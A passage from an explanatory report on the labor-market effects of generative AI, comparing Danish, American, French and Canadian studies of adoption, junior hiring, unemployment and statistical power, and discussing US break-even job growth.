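The most detailed comparison of AI adoption comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The statistics office could match every answer to monthly records of the person's pay, hours and occupation, and also follow everyone else at the same workplace.

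Humlum and Vestergaard measured how the earnings gap between chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before the release, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading.

The study divides workplaces by whether the employer encourages staff to use chatbots, as about 43% do. Where employers encourage it, 76% of workers have used a chatbot at work and 18% use one daily, compared with 41% and 7% where the employer does nothing. Within an occupation, a firm's recorded characteristics, such as its size and productivity, explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement. The two groups are therefore much alike in the recorded data, but firms that encourage chatbot use may differ in unrecorded ways, such as having more ambitious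 managers.

The estimated effects on earnings and hours are close to zero. The 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out average effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The 2026 version follows workers through December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2%, both for users' earnings and for total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more than they otherwise would have.

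How tight the 2% limit is depends on how much time chatbots save. Danish users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The share of staff who use chatbots is about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encourage their use. If the extra users save as much time as the others, staff at these workplaces save about 1% more of their working time than staff elsewhere (0.35 × 3%). If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, hours would have fallen by about 1% relative to other workplaces, which the Danish estimates can't exclude.

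The result for young workers is more informative. Early-career workers hold about 8% of the jobs in these occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, a decline like the one in US payroll records. But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard can exclude a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, used this limit to calculate that even if all the losses fell on young workers, employers would have turned at most about a third of the extra time saved into job cuts.

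Humlum and Vestergaard also calculate how much of the national decline chatbots could explain. If the share had fallen by the full third of a point at the 43% of workplaces that encourage their use, the national share would have fallen by 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual decline. This assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other workplaces, where many people use them anyway.

The method did detect that by December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and that those who moved had much faster earnings growth than other employed Danes. This makes it less likely that the data are too noisy to show anything. It doesn't prove that chatbots caused the moves, since people in a new job may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

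One reason employment didn't change may be that people spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, as about 85% of users said they did. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking the AI's writing or, for teachers, detecting homework done by a chatbot.

### American firms that recruit AI staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a large effect in the United States. They had no survey of AI use, so they looked for firms recruiting people to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They searched almost 200 million job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", and found 603,000 ads that contained at least one. Using a language model, they classified about 132,000 of these as ads for such "integrators". They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one integrator ad by March 2025. The 10,433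 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms in the data and had 16% of the jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles to count junior and senior staff at each firm. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing along its earlier trend. Almost all of the junior decline came from fewer hires, as in the payroll study.

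Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter gives about the same 9% decline, and it removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally. The decline was also concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a sample of job ads from firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in ads for juniors but not in ads for seniors, though the result for juniors alone is only marginally significant. This helps link the decline to specific tasks, because a general fall in demand for beginners would not obviously remove the tasks that AI does well from their job descriptions.

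The study counts a firm as a non-adopter if its staff use chatbots without a specialist to set them up, which makes its estimate of AI's effect on junior employment too small. There must be many such firms, since *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI. If AI lowers junior employment by 12% wherever firms use it, and a quarter of the supposed non-adopters use it as much as the adopters do, junior employment at the supposed non-adopters would fall by 3% on average. The measured difference between the two groups would then be only 9 percentage points, instead of 12.

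Firms classed as AI adopters because of their job ads may also differ from other firms in other ways. Adopters have 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms. About 24% of adopters are in the information industry, which includes software, compared with 6% of other firms. A company that is replacing junior staff with expensive engineers for reasons unrelated to AI might well also advertise for an AI specialist.

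### Copilot and a European survey

Firms that adopt AI don't always hire fewer beginners, so the American result for juniors isn't a general rule. Meng and Chen cite research by Matthew Baird, Mar Carpanelli, Brian Xu and Kevin Xu on GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Adoption of Copilot was associated with more entry-level hiring of software engineers, though many people expected the opposite in that occupation. Cheaper programming may have brought in enough new projects to keep more programmers busy, as in the example of the translation agency. Or firms already planning to expand may have bought Copilot for their growing teams. The association doesn't show which explanation is right.

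In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) looked for earlier signs of displacement by asking whether workers had lost or gained tasks because of new technology. The data come from a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. AI users may report more changes just because their occupations were already changing, so Henseke relied on differences between countries in how common AI use is within similar occupations, and found no clear effect on either lost or new tasks. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the questions covered new technology in general, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of AI.

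### Why firms adopt, and when they act

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not removes the effect of shocks to an occupation, but it can introduce bias because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing firm can afford to experiment with AI, which makes AI's effect on employment look better than it is. A firm in trouble may adopt AI to cut costs, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

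Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether junior employment at firms that adopted AI reacts unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no sign that it does. Their results also held when they compared firms within the same industry. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, since firms that allow it seem to have adopted generative AI sooner and may hire fewer beginners regardless of AI. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm doesn't remove the effect of remote work, because it falls mainly on juniors.

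Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), tried to remove the effect of firms choosing for themselves whether to adopt AI. They predicted European firms' adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, much as the robot study used European robot data to avoid the influence of local problems. In data on more than 12,000 firms, AI raised productivity by about 4% and did not reduce employment. A boom in one industry on both continents could still distort the result, and a firm's total employment can stay the same while it replaces beginners with experienced staff.

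Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI. A company that expects software to do its junior work in two years might stop recruiting juniors now, since that is easier than dismissing them later. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that this is why junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when most of these firms had not yet posted their first ad for an AI integrator. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors did rise steeply at that time.

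Another of their results is evidence against this explanation. When they aligned firms by the date of each firm's first integrator ad, junior employment was flat relative to other firms for the eight quarters before the ad. It began to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after eight quarters. If firms that advertised in late 2024 had cut junior hiring in early 2023 because of what they expected from AI, the fall should show up before their ads. The timing around the ads is the best evidence in the study that adoption itself matters, but it makes the sudden drop in early 2023 harder to explain.

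If Danish employers froze junior hiring because of what they had read about AI, whether or not they encouraged their own staff to use it, employment of young workers would fall equally at both kinds of workplace. Comparing the two would then not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the national decline, alongside the state of the economy.

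### When the adopter takes its rival's customers

Two hypothetical firms each have 90 workers and handle 900 orders a month, or ten per worker. One adopts AI and can now handle 12.5 orders per worker. Customers still place 1,800 orders in total, but some may switch to the firm with AI because it has become cheaper or faster.

| Orders that move to the adopter | Adopter's workers | Rival's workers | Adopter's change minus rival's change | Change in total employment |
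|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 90 | −18 | −18 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| 200 | 88 | 70 | +18 | −22 |

AI eliminates about the same number of jobs in every row, but comparing firms that use AI with those that don't can show a large loss, no effect or a large gain, depending on how many customers switch to the firms using AI. In the bottom row, a researcher would conclude that AI protects jobs, even though 22 of the 180 jobs are gone. The French manufacturers that bought robots also grew at their competitors' expense. Total employment would be higher if lower prices brought in new orders, but the comparison would not fully capture that gain if firms without AI benefited too.

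The middle row matters for Denmark because the comparison gives an estimate of zero when both kinds of firm have equal losses. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers must be small, since adopters can affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes. In the middle row the adopter's employment does change, but the comparison can't detect it because the rival's falls by the same amount. Equal losses would be a coincidence, and other Danish evidence makes them less likely. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy, and 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said that AI had not affected their pay. But both facts concern workers of all ages, so they are weak evidence about young people who were never hired and wouldn't appear among the employed workers in the survey.

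### What could reconcile the two results

Chance is unlikely to have hidden a 9% fall in junior employment at Danish workplaces that encourage AI use, relative to other workplaces. A fall that large would have lowered the share of early-career workers there by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest difference the Danish estimates allow.

The studies may both be right because they compare different things. A Danish employer who encourages chatbot use may only send an email, while an American firm with an integrator is paying someone to rebuild its work around AI. Suppose that moving from no AI use to full use cuts junior jobs by 9%. The share of workers using chatbots is only 35 percentage points higher where Danish employers encourage it, so encouragement would cut junior jobs by about 3% and lower the early-career share by about 0.2 points, which is too small for the Danish study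 to rule out. But the gap in AI use between American adopters and other firms is also smaller than 100 points, so differences in use probably explain only part of the difference between the studies' results. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable effect at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and the employer's own chatbot, where 93% of staff had used a chatbot.

Differences between the firms that adopt AI and those that don't could explain much of the rest. Danish firms that encourage chatbot use are similar to those that don't, while American adopters are large and often in technology, an industry that was cutting back after a hiring boom. The steady trends before 2023 are some evidence against this explanation, but they can't rule out a shock other than AI that hit these firms, and especially their junior workers, that year.

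"Junior" also means different things in the American and Danish data. Hosseini and Lichtinger classify people by the level of their job, so their juniors, who make up 41% of staff at American adopters, include many people who are no longer young. The Danish figure counts people early in their careers. Cuts to low-level jobs held by 40-year-olds would affect only the American result.

Labor law probably matters less than it did for robots in Germany, because hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found that American employers were also changing the tasks within jobs, so American firms did not simply respond sooner while Danish ones reorganized tasks. From late 2023 to mid-2025, American job ads included less work that AI can do. About 39% of that shift came from changed tasks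 within the same kinds of job, and 52% came from employers advertising different jobs.

Different end dates can't explain the disagreement either. The American decline had reached 9% by about mid-2024, which the Danish records cover. But the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones in March 2025, so neither study covers the later months, when the US payroll gap widened and AI systems became able to complete much longer tasks on their own.

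## National surveys that find no effect, and what they can rule out

Economists who use national surveys have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment or unemployment. Nearly all the American results come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The CPS is public, covers workers at every kind of employer, and goes back decades, so researchers can check whether a pattern began before ChatGPT. But studies of the same households aren't independent evidence. If the survey happened to reach too few unemployed programmers in 2025, all of these studies undercount them.

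### The mix of occupations

The best-known result comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Its researchers reason in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that if AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations it can do. They track how far the mix of occupations has moved from its starting point, which an index of this kind measures as

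$$\text{change in mix} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| s_{i,\text{now}} - s_{i,\text{start}} \right|$$

where *s* is an occupation's share of all jobs. If clerks fall from 10% to 7% of jobs and nurses rise from 5% to 8%, the index is 3%.

In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than at the same stage after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before the release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure hardly changed, and workers in exposed jobs did not become a larger share of the unemployed. The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss a small effect on jobs, but not a large one.

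Some job losses would not move the index. If employers cut every occupation by 3%, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. The index would also stay at zero if accounting firms replaced their beginners with an equal number of experienced accountants.

The Budget Lab has repeated the analysis regularly. In early 2026 it still called fears about AI and jobs "largely speculative", according to Fortune (2026). Its October 14, 2026 analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

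In a May 2026 follow-up, Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn compared exposed occupations directly with others and found no clear relative decline. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to less exposed occupations whose earlier employment trends match those of the exposed ones. For example, if employment of accountants had been growing like that of electricians but not cooks, the comparison would give electricians far more weight than cooks.

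*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the reweighting can change the result, using CPS data from 2010 to August 2025. A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that ChatGPT had raised unemployment in exposed occupations by 1.2 percentage points relative to others. But unemployment in the two groups had been moving differently long before 2022, probably in part because less exposed workers were still recovering from the Great Recession in the early years. After reweighting, the estimated effect was negligible.

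Chen and colleagues also found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 at 2010 prices, which they take as a sign that AI makes workers more productive. The increase could also come from firms hiring fewer beginners, which raises average pay. In April 2024, the survey also stopped recording very high earnings at a fixed cap and began recording them as the average of the top 3%. This could account for part of the increase, since exposed jobs tend to pay well.

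### Unemployment in exposed occupations

*AI and Jobs* (2025), by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, examines whether AI has displaced workers. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Unemployment figures would miss displaced workers who retired or changed careers, but people in the most exposed jobs were no more likely than in 2022 to have left the labor force a year later, and they were less likely than in 2018 to have moved to a less exposed occupation.

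They repeated the tests with five exposure scores. Three showed no difference in unemployment, and two showed small relative increases of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points for the most exposed workers. Both of those scores use task ratings made by language models, and the payroll study of young workers uses one of them. An extra 0.2 percentage points of unemployment in a fifth of the labor force is about 70,000 people.

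Eckhardt and Goldschlag also describe how AI could eliminate jobs without displacing the workers it is most able to replace. Suppose a firm has one highly skilled employee and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled employee's tasks, the skilled employee uses the free time to do some of the others' work, and the firm lays off one of the less skilled employees. The lost job is in a less exposed occupation, so comparing occupations by exposure would make AI appear to help exposed workers. Total employment in industries with many exposed workers should still fall in that case, but they found it had grown steadily since the pandemic.

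Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. But a smaller rise could have gone undetected, and one percentage point of unemployment in a quarter of the US labor force is more than 400,000 people.

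Unemployment is also a poor measure of slow displacement, because most people don't stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen, in their paper on what null results exclude, put the chance of leaving unemployment at 45% a month, counting both people who find work and people who stop looking. Suppose AI eliminates 0.1% of exposed jobs every month and everyone who loses one starts looking for work. The number of unemployed settles where as many people leave each month as arrive:

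$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.45} \approx 0.22\%$$

After 39 months, AI would have eliminated 3.9% of the exposed jobs but raised unemployment in the group by only 0.2 percentage points, an increase that Massenkoff and McCrory's test would probably miss.

### People who never get the first job

If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the beginners they don't hire may not appear in these unemployment figures. The CPS assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation, not the one they want. *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an article by Atkinson and Yamco for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives the example of a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job. If the graduate last worked in a café, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker.

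The survey interviews the same households several times, so Atkinson and Yamco could follow people into and out of work. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. Layoffs don't explain the fall, because young people in those jobs were not becoming unemployed more often. Nor had it become harder for unemployed young people to find exposed jobs than other jobs.

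The weakness was among people, such as students, who moved straight from outside the labor force into a job. For young entrants, the chance of starting in a highly exposed job within the first month fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023, while the chance of starting in one of the least exposed jobs held steady. Atkinson and Yamco found no such pattern in earlier business cycles. They caution that something else related to exposure, such as education, could be the cause.

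The Anthropic study found something similar. Among people aged 22 to 25, the share who started a new job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share who started one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2%. The drop became visible in 2024. The average rate for exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference, and older workers saw no such fall. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school, so these figures don't show how many are out of work.

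Weak hiring of this kind hardly affects national figures, because people aged 20 to 24 are only about 9% of the labor force. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every young worker missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Young people in the most exposed jobs are about 1.5% of all workers (16.4% of 9%). If a fifth of them, about the size of the payroll gap, moved to other occupations, the Yale index would rise by only 0.3 points.

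### Graduates in the summer of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses CPS data through August 2026 to study the group most likely to be affected, people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market, than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

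Unemployment among these graduates did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

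*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published the same month, reports much worse outcomes. It compares college majors and finds that for new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

Both results could be right. A software graduate who works in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. Fairlie and Wu also include graduates of every major. If a fifth of graduates have a highly exposed major and their employment rate falls by five points, the rate for all graduates falls by only one point.

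### France and Canada

Studies from France and Canada seem to disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026), a study for France's central bank, the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. The shortfall is about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms.

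Fewer departures could explain some of the missing hires. If 20 of a company's 100 employees leave each year and it replaces them all, it hires 20 people. If there are few openings elsewhere and only 14 leave, it hires 14, which is 30% fewer, without cutting any positions. This wouldn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations unless departures also fell more there. Remote work is another possible explanation, since Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

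CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Canada's national statistics office found little evidence that AI caused the weaker youth hiring. Jobs with little exposure to AI also became harder for young Canadians to get, which suggests a general slowdown. But a general slowdown doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI in exposed jobs. The French result concerns this additional effect, while the Canadian one concerns what caused most of the decline, so the two may not conflict.

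### How large an effect could hide

Researchers usually report no effect when their estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Suppose a study estimates that employment in exposed occupations fell by 1% relative to other occupations, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the survey had happened to pick other households. The usual 95% confidence interval is

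$$-1 \pm 1.96 \times 2 = \text{about } -4.9 \text{ to } +2.9$$

This interval includes both zero and a 4% loss, so the effect isn't statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a loss that large.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. If the true loss were 4%, estimates from many such surveys would scatter around −4%, and only those below −3.9% would be statistically significant. About half of the estimates would fall below that threshold, so the study's power is about 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take a sample about twice as large.

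To judge whether these studies are precise enough, we need to know how large an effect to expect. In surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which Meng and Chen cite, US workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. They reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If AI saves 2% of hours and employers turn all of that saving into job cuts, a company that needed 1,000 workers now needs 980. Across the United States, a 2% cut would be about three million jobs.

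If all the savings came from the more exposed half of the workforce, employment there would fall by 4% relative to the other half, and the study in the example would miss that loss about half the time. If the savings were equal in both halves, the study would find no effect.

Meng and Chen did this calculation with real data. They repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the CPS from early 2022 to early 2026 and found that employment in exposed occupations had grown about 1.3% more than in others, with a confidence interval from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. Their assumptions about AI use imply that exposed workers spent about 12.8 percentage points more of their time using AI. In simplified form, the largest loss that the data allow is

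$$\frac{5.0}{12.8} \approx 0.39$$

or a 0.39% fall in employment for each 1% of working time spent using AI. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they use it. If employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts, the figure would therefore be 0.36, and relative employment would have fallen by about 4.6%. This is just inside the confidence interval, so the data can't exclude it.

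The margin is very thin. In a version that removed the 2015–2019 trend, the upper limit was 0.38. Meng and Chen first estimated this limit with 499 random resamplings of the occupations, and the result seemed to exclude full conversion. With almost two million resamplings, the result no longer excluded it. A second comparison, based on Chandar's design, gave an upper limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

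The 12.8 points depend on the assumption that AI use is proportional to exposure, so that an occupation with twice the score has twice the AI hours. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI use rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as this assumption implies. If the same held for individual occupations, exposed workers would spend only about 3 percentage points more of their time using AI. Full conversion would then lower their relative employment by about 1%, too small a change to detect in these data. Meng and Chen warn that data on such broad groups can't establish how AI use varies between individual occupations.

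They also assume that AI affects employment the same way in every occupation, and they made several choices about the data after seeing the results. They present their limits as conditional on these assumptions and don't claim to show what caused any change in employment.

Assuming that all the time workers save turns into job losses probably overstates those losses, because people may spend that time on other work, as most Danish chatbot users said they did. But the resulting estimate isn't an upper limit on all job losses from AI, because if a company replaces its whole call center with software, nobody is left there to report time saved.

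Workers who move from exposed to less exposed occupations also distort the comparison, because they widen the employment gap between the two groups without changing total employment. A study of unemployment would find no effect, even if these workers now earn much less.

For narrow groups, the size of the survey is the biggest limit. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. If a month's survey includes 1,000 of them, the standard error is

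$$\sqrt{\frac{0.056 \times 0.944}{1000}} \approx 0.73 \text{ percentage points}$$

The difference between two such monthly estimates has a margin of error of about two points, so a rise in unemployment from 5.6% to 7.5% would not be statistically significant. Combining several months reduces the error, but by less than it would if the survey interviewed new people each time. Atkinson and Yamco used 12-month averages to reduce the error, but averaging also makes sudden changes harder to see.

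The CPS is also missing October 2025, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect the household survey that month during the federal government shutdown. Researchers who follow people from one month to the next can't observe who found a job between September and October or between October and November, so they lose a sixth of that year's monthly transitions. In government payroll data, the gap for young workers in exposed industries was growing at that time.

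## Slow US job growth in 2025 and 2026: fewer workers, weak demand or AI

Comparisons between occupations can't show how many jobs the whole country is missing. The best-known estimate for office work is 1.5 million missing jobs, from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think employers mostly stopped hiring for these jobs instead of laying people off. They suspect AI is a cause, but also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

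RAISE US has more than $500 million to retrain workers as AI spreads, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Such a group has some interest in finding a problem, but the size of the gap depends mainly on the years the researchers chose for the trend.

### How the base period changes the gap

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, published an estimate twice as large. It uses the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. Employment in early 2026 was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below where that growth would have taken it from the end of 2019, compared with a gap of 4.5% in the November report. The two estimates seem to cover slightly different sets of jobs, but the choice of base period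 probably matters more.

Both calculations work roughly like this, where *g* is yearly growth in the base period and *t* is the number of years since 2019:

$$\text{expected jobs} = \text{jobs in 2019} \times (1 + g)^t$$

In an invented example, a country has 30 million office jobs at the end of 2019, 31.7 million at the end of 2022 and 31.0 million at the end of 2026.

| Assumed yearly growth | Actual jobs minus trend, 2022 | Actual jobs minus trend, 2026 |
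|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | +0.8 million | −1.2 million |
| 1.5% | +0.3 million | −2.3 million |
| 1.9% | 0 | −3.2 million |

Whether companies seem to have hired too many people during the pandemic also depends on the growth rate used for the trend. Levanon's argument against overhiring relies on the 1.9% rate, which implies that companies had only caught up with the trend by 2022, so the end of a hiring boom can't explain the later gap. If the rate is 1.0%, they had 800,000 more workers than the trend predicted, and some later cuts would have been likely without AI.

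A trend from 2005 to 2019 includes the Great Recession, which lowers the trend's growth rate. Levanon's period has no recession, but unemployment fell throughout it, so companies could hire people who had been out of work. That source of workers eventually runs out, so 1.9% a year is probably too fast for a long-run trend.

Levanon also argues that the missing jobs reflect more than a correction in technology, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because official statistics count many programmers and computer consultants under professional services, the sector with two-thirds of the missing jobs.

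The gap can be estimated without a pre-pandemic trend. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment is about 159 million, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), so it has grown by roughly 2.4%. If white-collar jobs had grown at the same rate, there would be about 1.5 million more of them. This estimate matches the November report by coincidence, and starting near the top of the hiring boom makes the gap larger. Still, the estimate shows that a general slowdown in employment can't explain the whole shortfall in office jobs.

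Weak demand for what offices produce doesn't explain the decline in office jobs well either. These industries kept increasing their output while cutting jobs, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Levanon takes the resulting rise in productivity as a sign of AI. But productivity could also have risen because companies sent work abroad or closed their least productive teams, as furniture makers did when imports arrived.

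According to the November report, the entry-level share of job ads in industries with widespread AI use was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. However, that average includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, when companies may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

### How many new jobs the country needs

The US labor force once grew by 2% a year but has been shrinking since January 2025, as Wolfers (2026) explains in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* Baby boomers are retiring and fewer immigrants are replacing them. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country than entered it in 2025. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), an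 update from December, projects that net migration will probably be negative in 2026 too. Any trend based on the years before 2020 therefore wrongly assumes that the supply of workers is still growing as it did then.

Economists use the term break-even for the number of jobs that employers must add each month to keep unemployment steady. The Chicago Fed calculates it from the total number of jobs the economy needs:

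$$\text{jobs needed} = \text{population} \times p \times (1 - u) \times k$$

Here *p* is the participation rate and *u* the unemployment rate, both at their normal long-run levels. The factor *k* converts the number of employed people in the household survey into the number of jobs on payrolls. Break-even is the monthly change in this total.

In November 2026, participation was 61.8% and unemployment 4.0%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*. In May, 162.8 million people were working, according to HRExaminer's *Peak Workforce*, and payrolls had about 159 million jobs, which makes *k* about 0.98. If these rates are close to normal, every additional adult requires

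$$0.618 \times 0.96 \times 0.98 \approx 0.58 \text{ jobs}$$

Kolko's *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* reports projected population growth of 819,000 in 2026, or about 68,000 a month. If all of them were adults, the economy would need about 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. But an aging population lowers labor force participation. If participation falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, about 46,000 of the country's 275 million adults leave the labor force each month, and the economy needs about 43,000 fewer new jobs. Break-even job growth is then about −3,000 a month, meaning employers could cut that many jobs without raising unemployment.

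Estimates of break-even job growth vary mainly because nobody knows how many immigrants are arriving and leaving. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) estimates break-even at 15,000 jobs a month if 77,000 more people leave than arrive each month, and 87,000 if 48,000 more arrive than leave. Wolfers lists estimates of 77,000 jobs a month from the Kansas City Fed, 20,000 from Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, and 5,000 from staff at the Federal Reserve Board. The Dallas Fed estimates that break-even fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to roughly 10,000 in July 2025 and averaged −3,000 over the rest of that year.

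Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month in the three months to November 2026. That is more than enough to keep unemployment steady by most of these estimates, but too few by the Kansas City Fed's. The loss of 6,000 jobs in November alone means very little. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) cites a calculation by Fed economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos that, with break-even near zero, employment is almost as likely to fall in a given month as to rise. They expected that even a one-month loss of 100,000 jobs would not be unusual in 2026.

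Break-even estimates can also hide weak demand. A 58-year-old who gives up after a year of failed applications leaves the labor force just as a retiree does. If economists attribute the resulting fall in participation to aging, their break-even estimate drops, and slow hiring looks harmless. The Dallas Fed's model lets participation vary over time, so it may have this problem. The Chicago Fed tries to avoid it by using a long-run participation rate, but it must still judge how much of a recent decline is permanent.

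### Fewer workers or fewer openings

Pay, vacancies and the length of job searches help to separate the two explanations, as pay did for the years after 1999. When workers are scarce, vacancies stay open longer and unemployed people find jobs quickly, whereas weak demand for workers reduces vacancies and makes searches longer.

A lack of workers clearly doesn't fully explain the slow job growth in 2025, because unemployment rose from 4.0% in January to about 4.5% in November. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Labor Force Analysis For November 2025* (2025) found that unemployment among US-born workers rose from 3.9% to 4.3% in a year when the foreign-born workforce shrank by more than a million. If employers had wanted as many workers as before, the departures should have made it easier for others to find jobs. But immigrants also spend money, so their departure reduces demand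 for workers as well as supply. Gould (2025) points out in *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth* that the federal government was also cutting staff.

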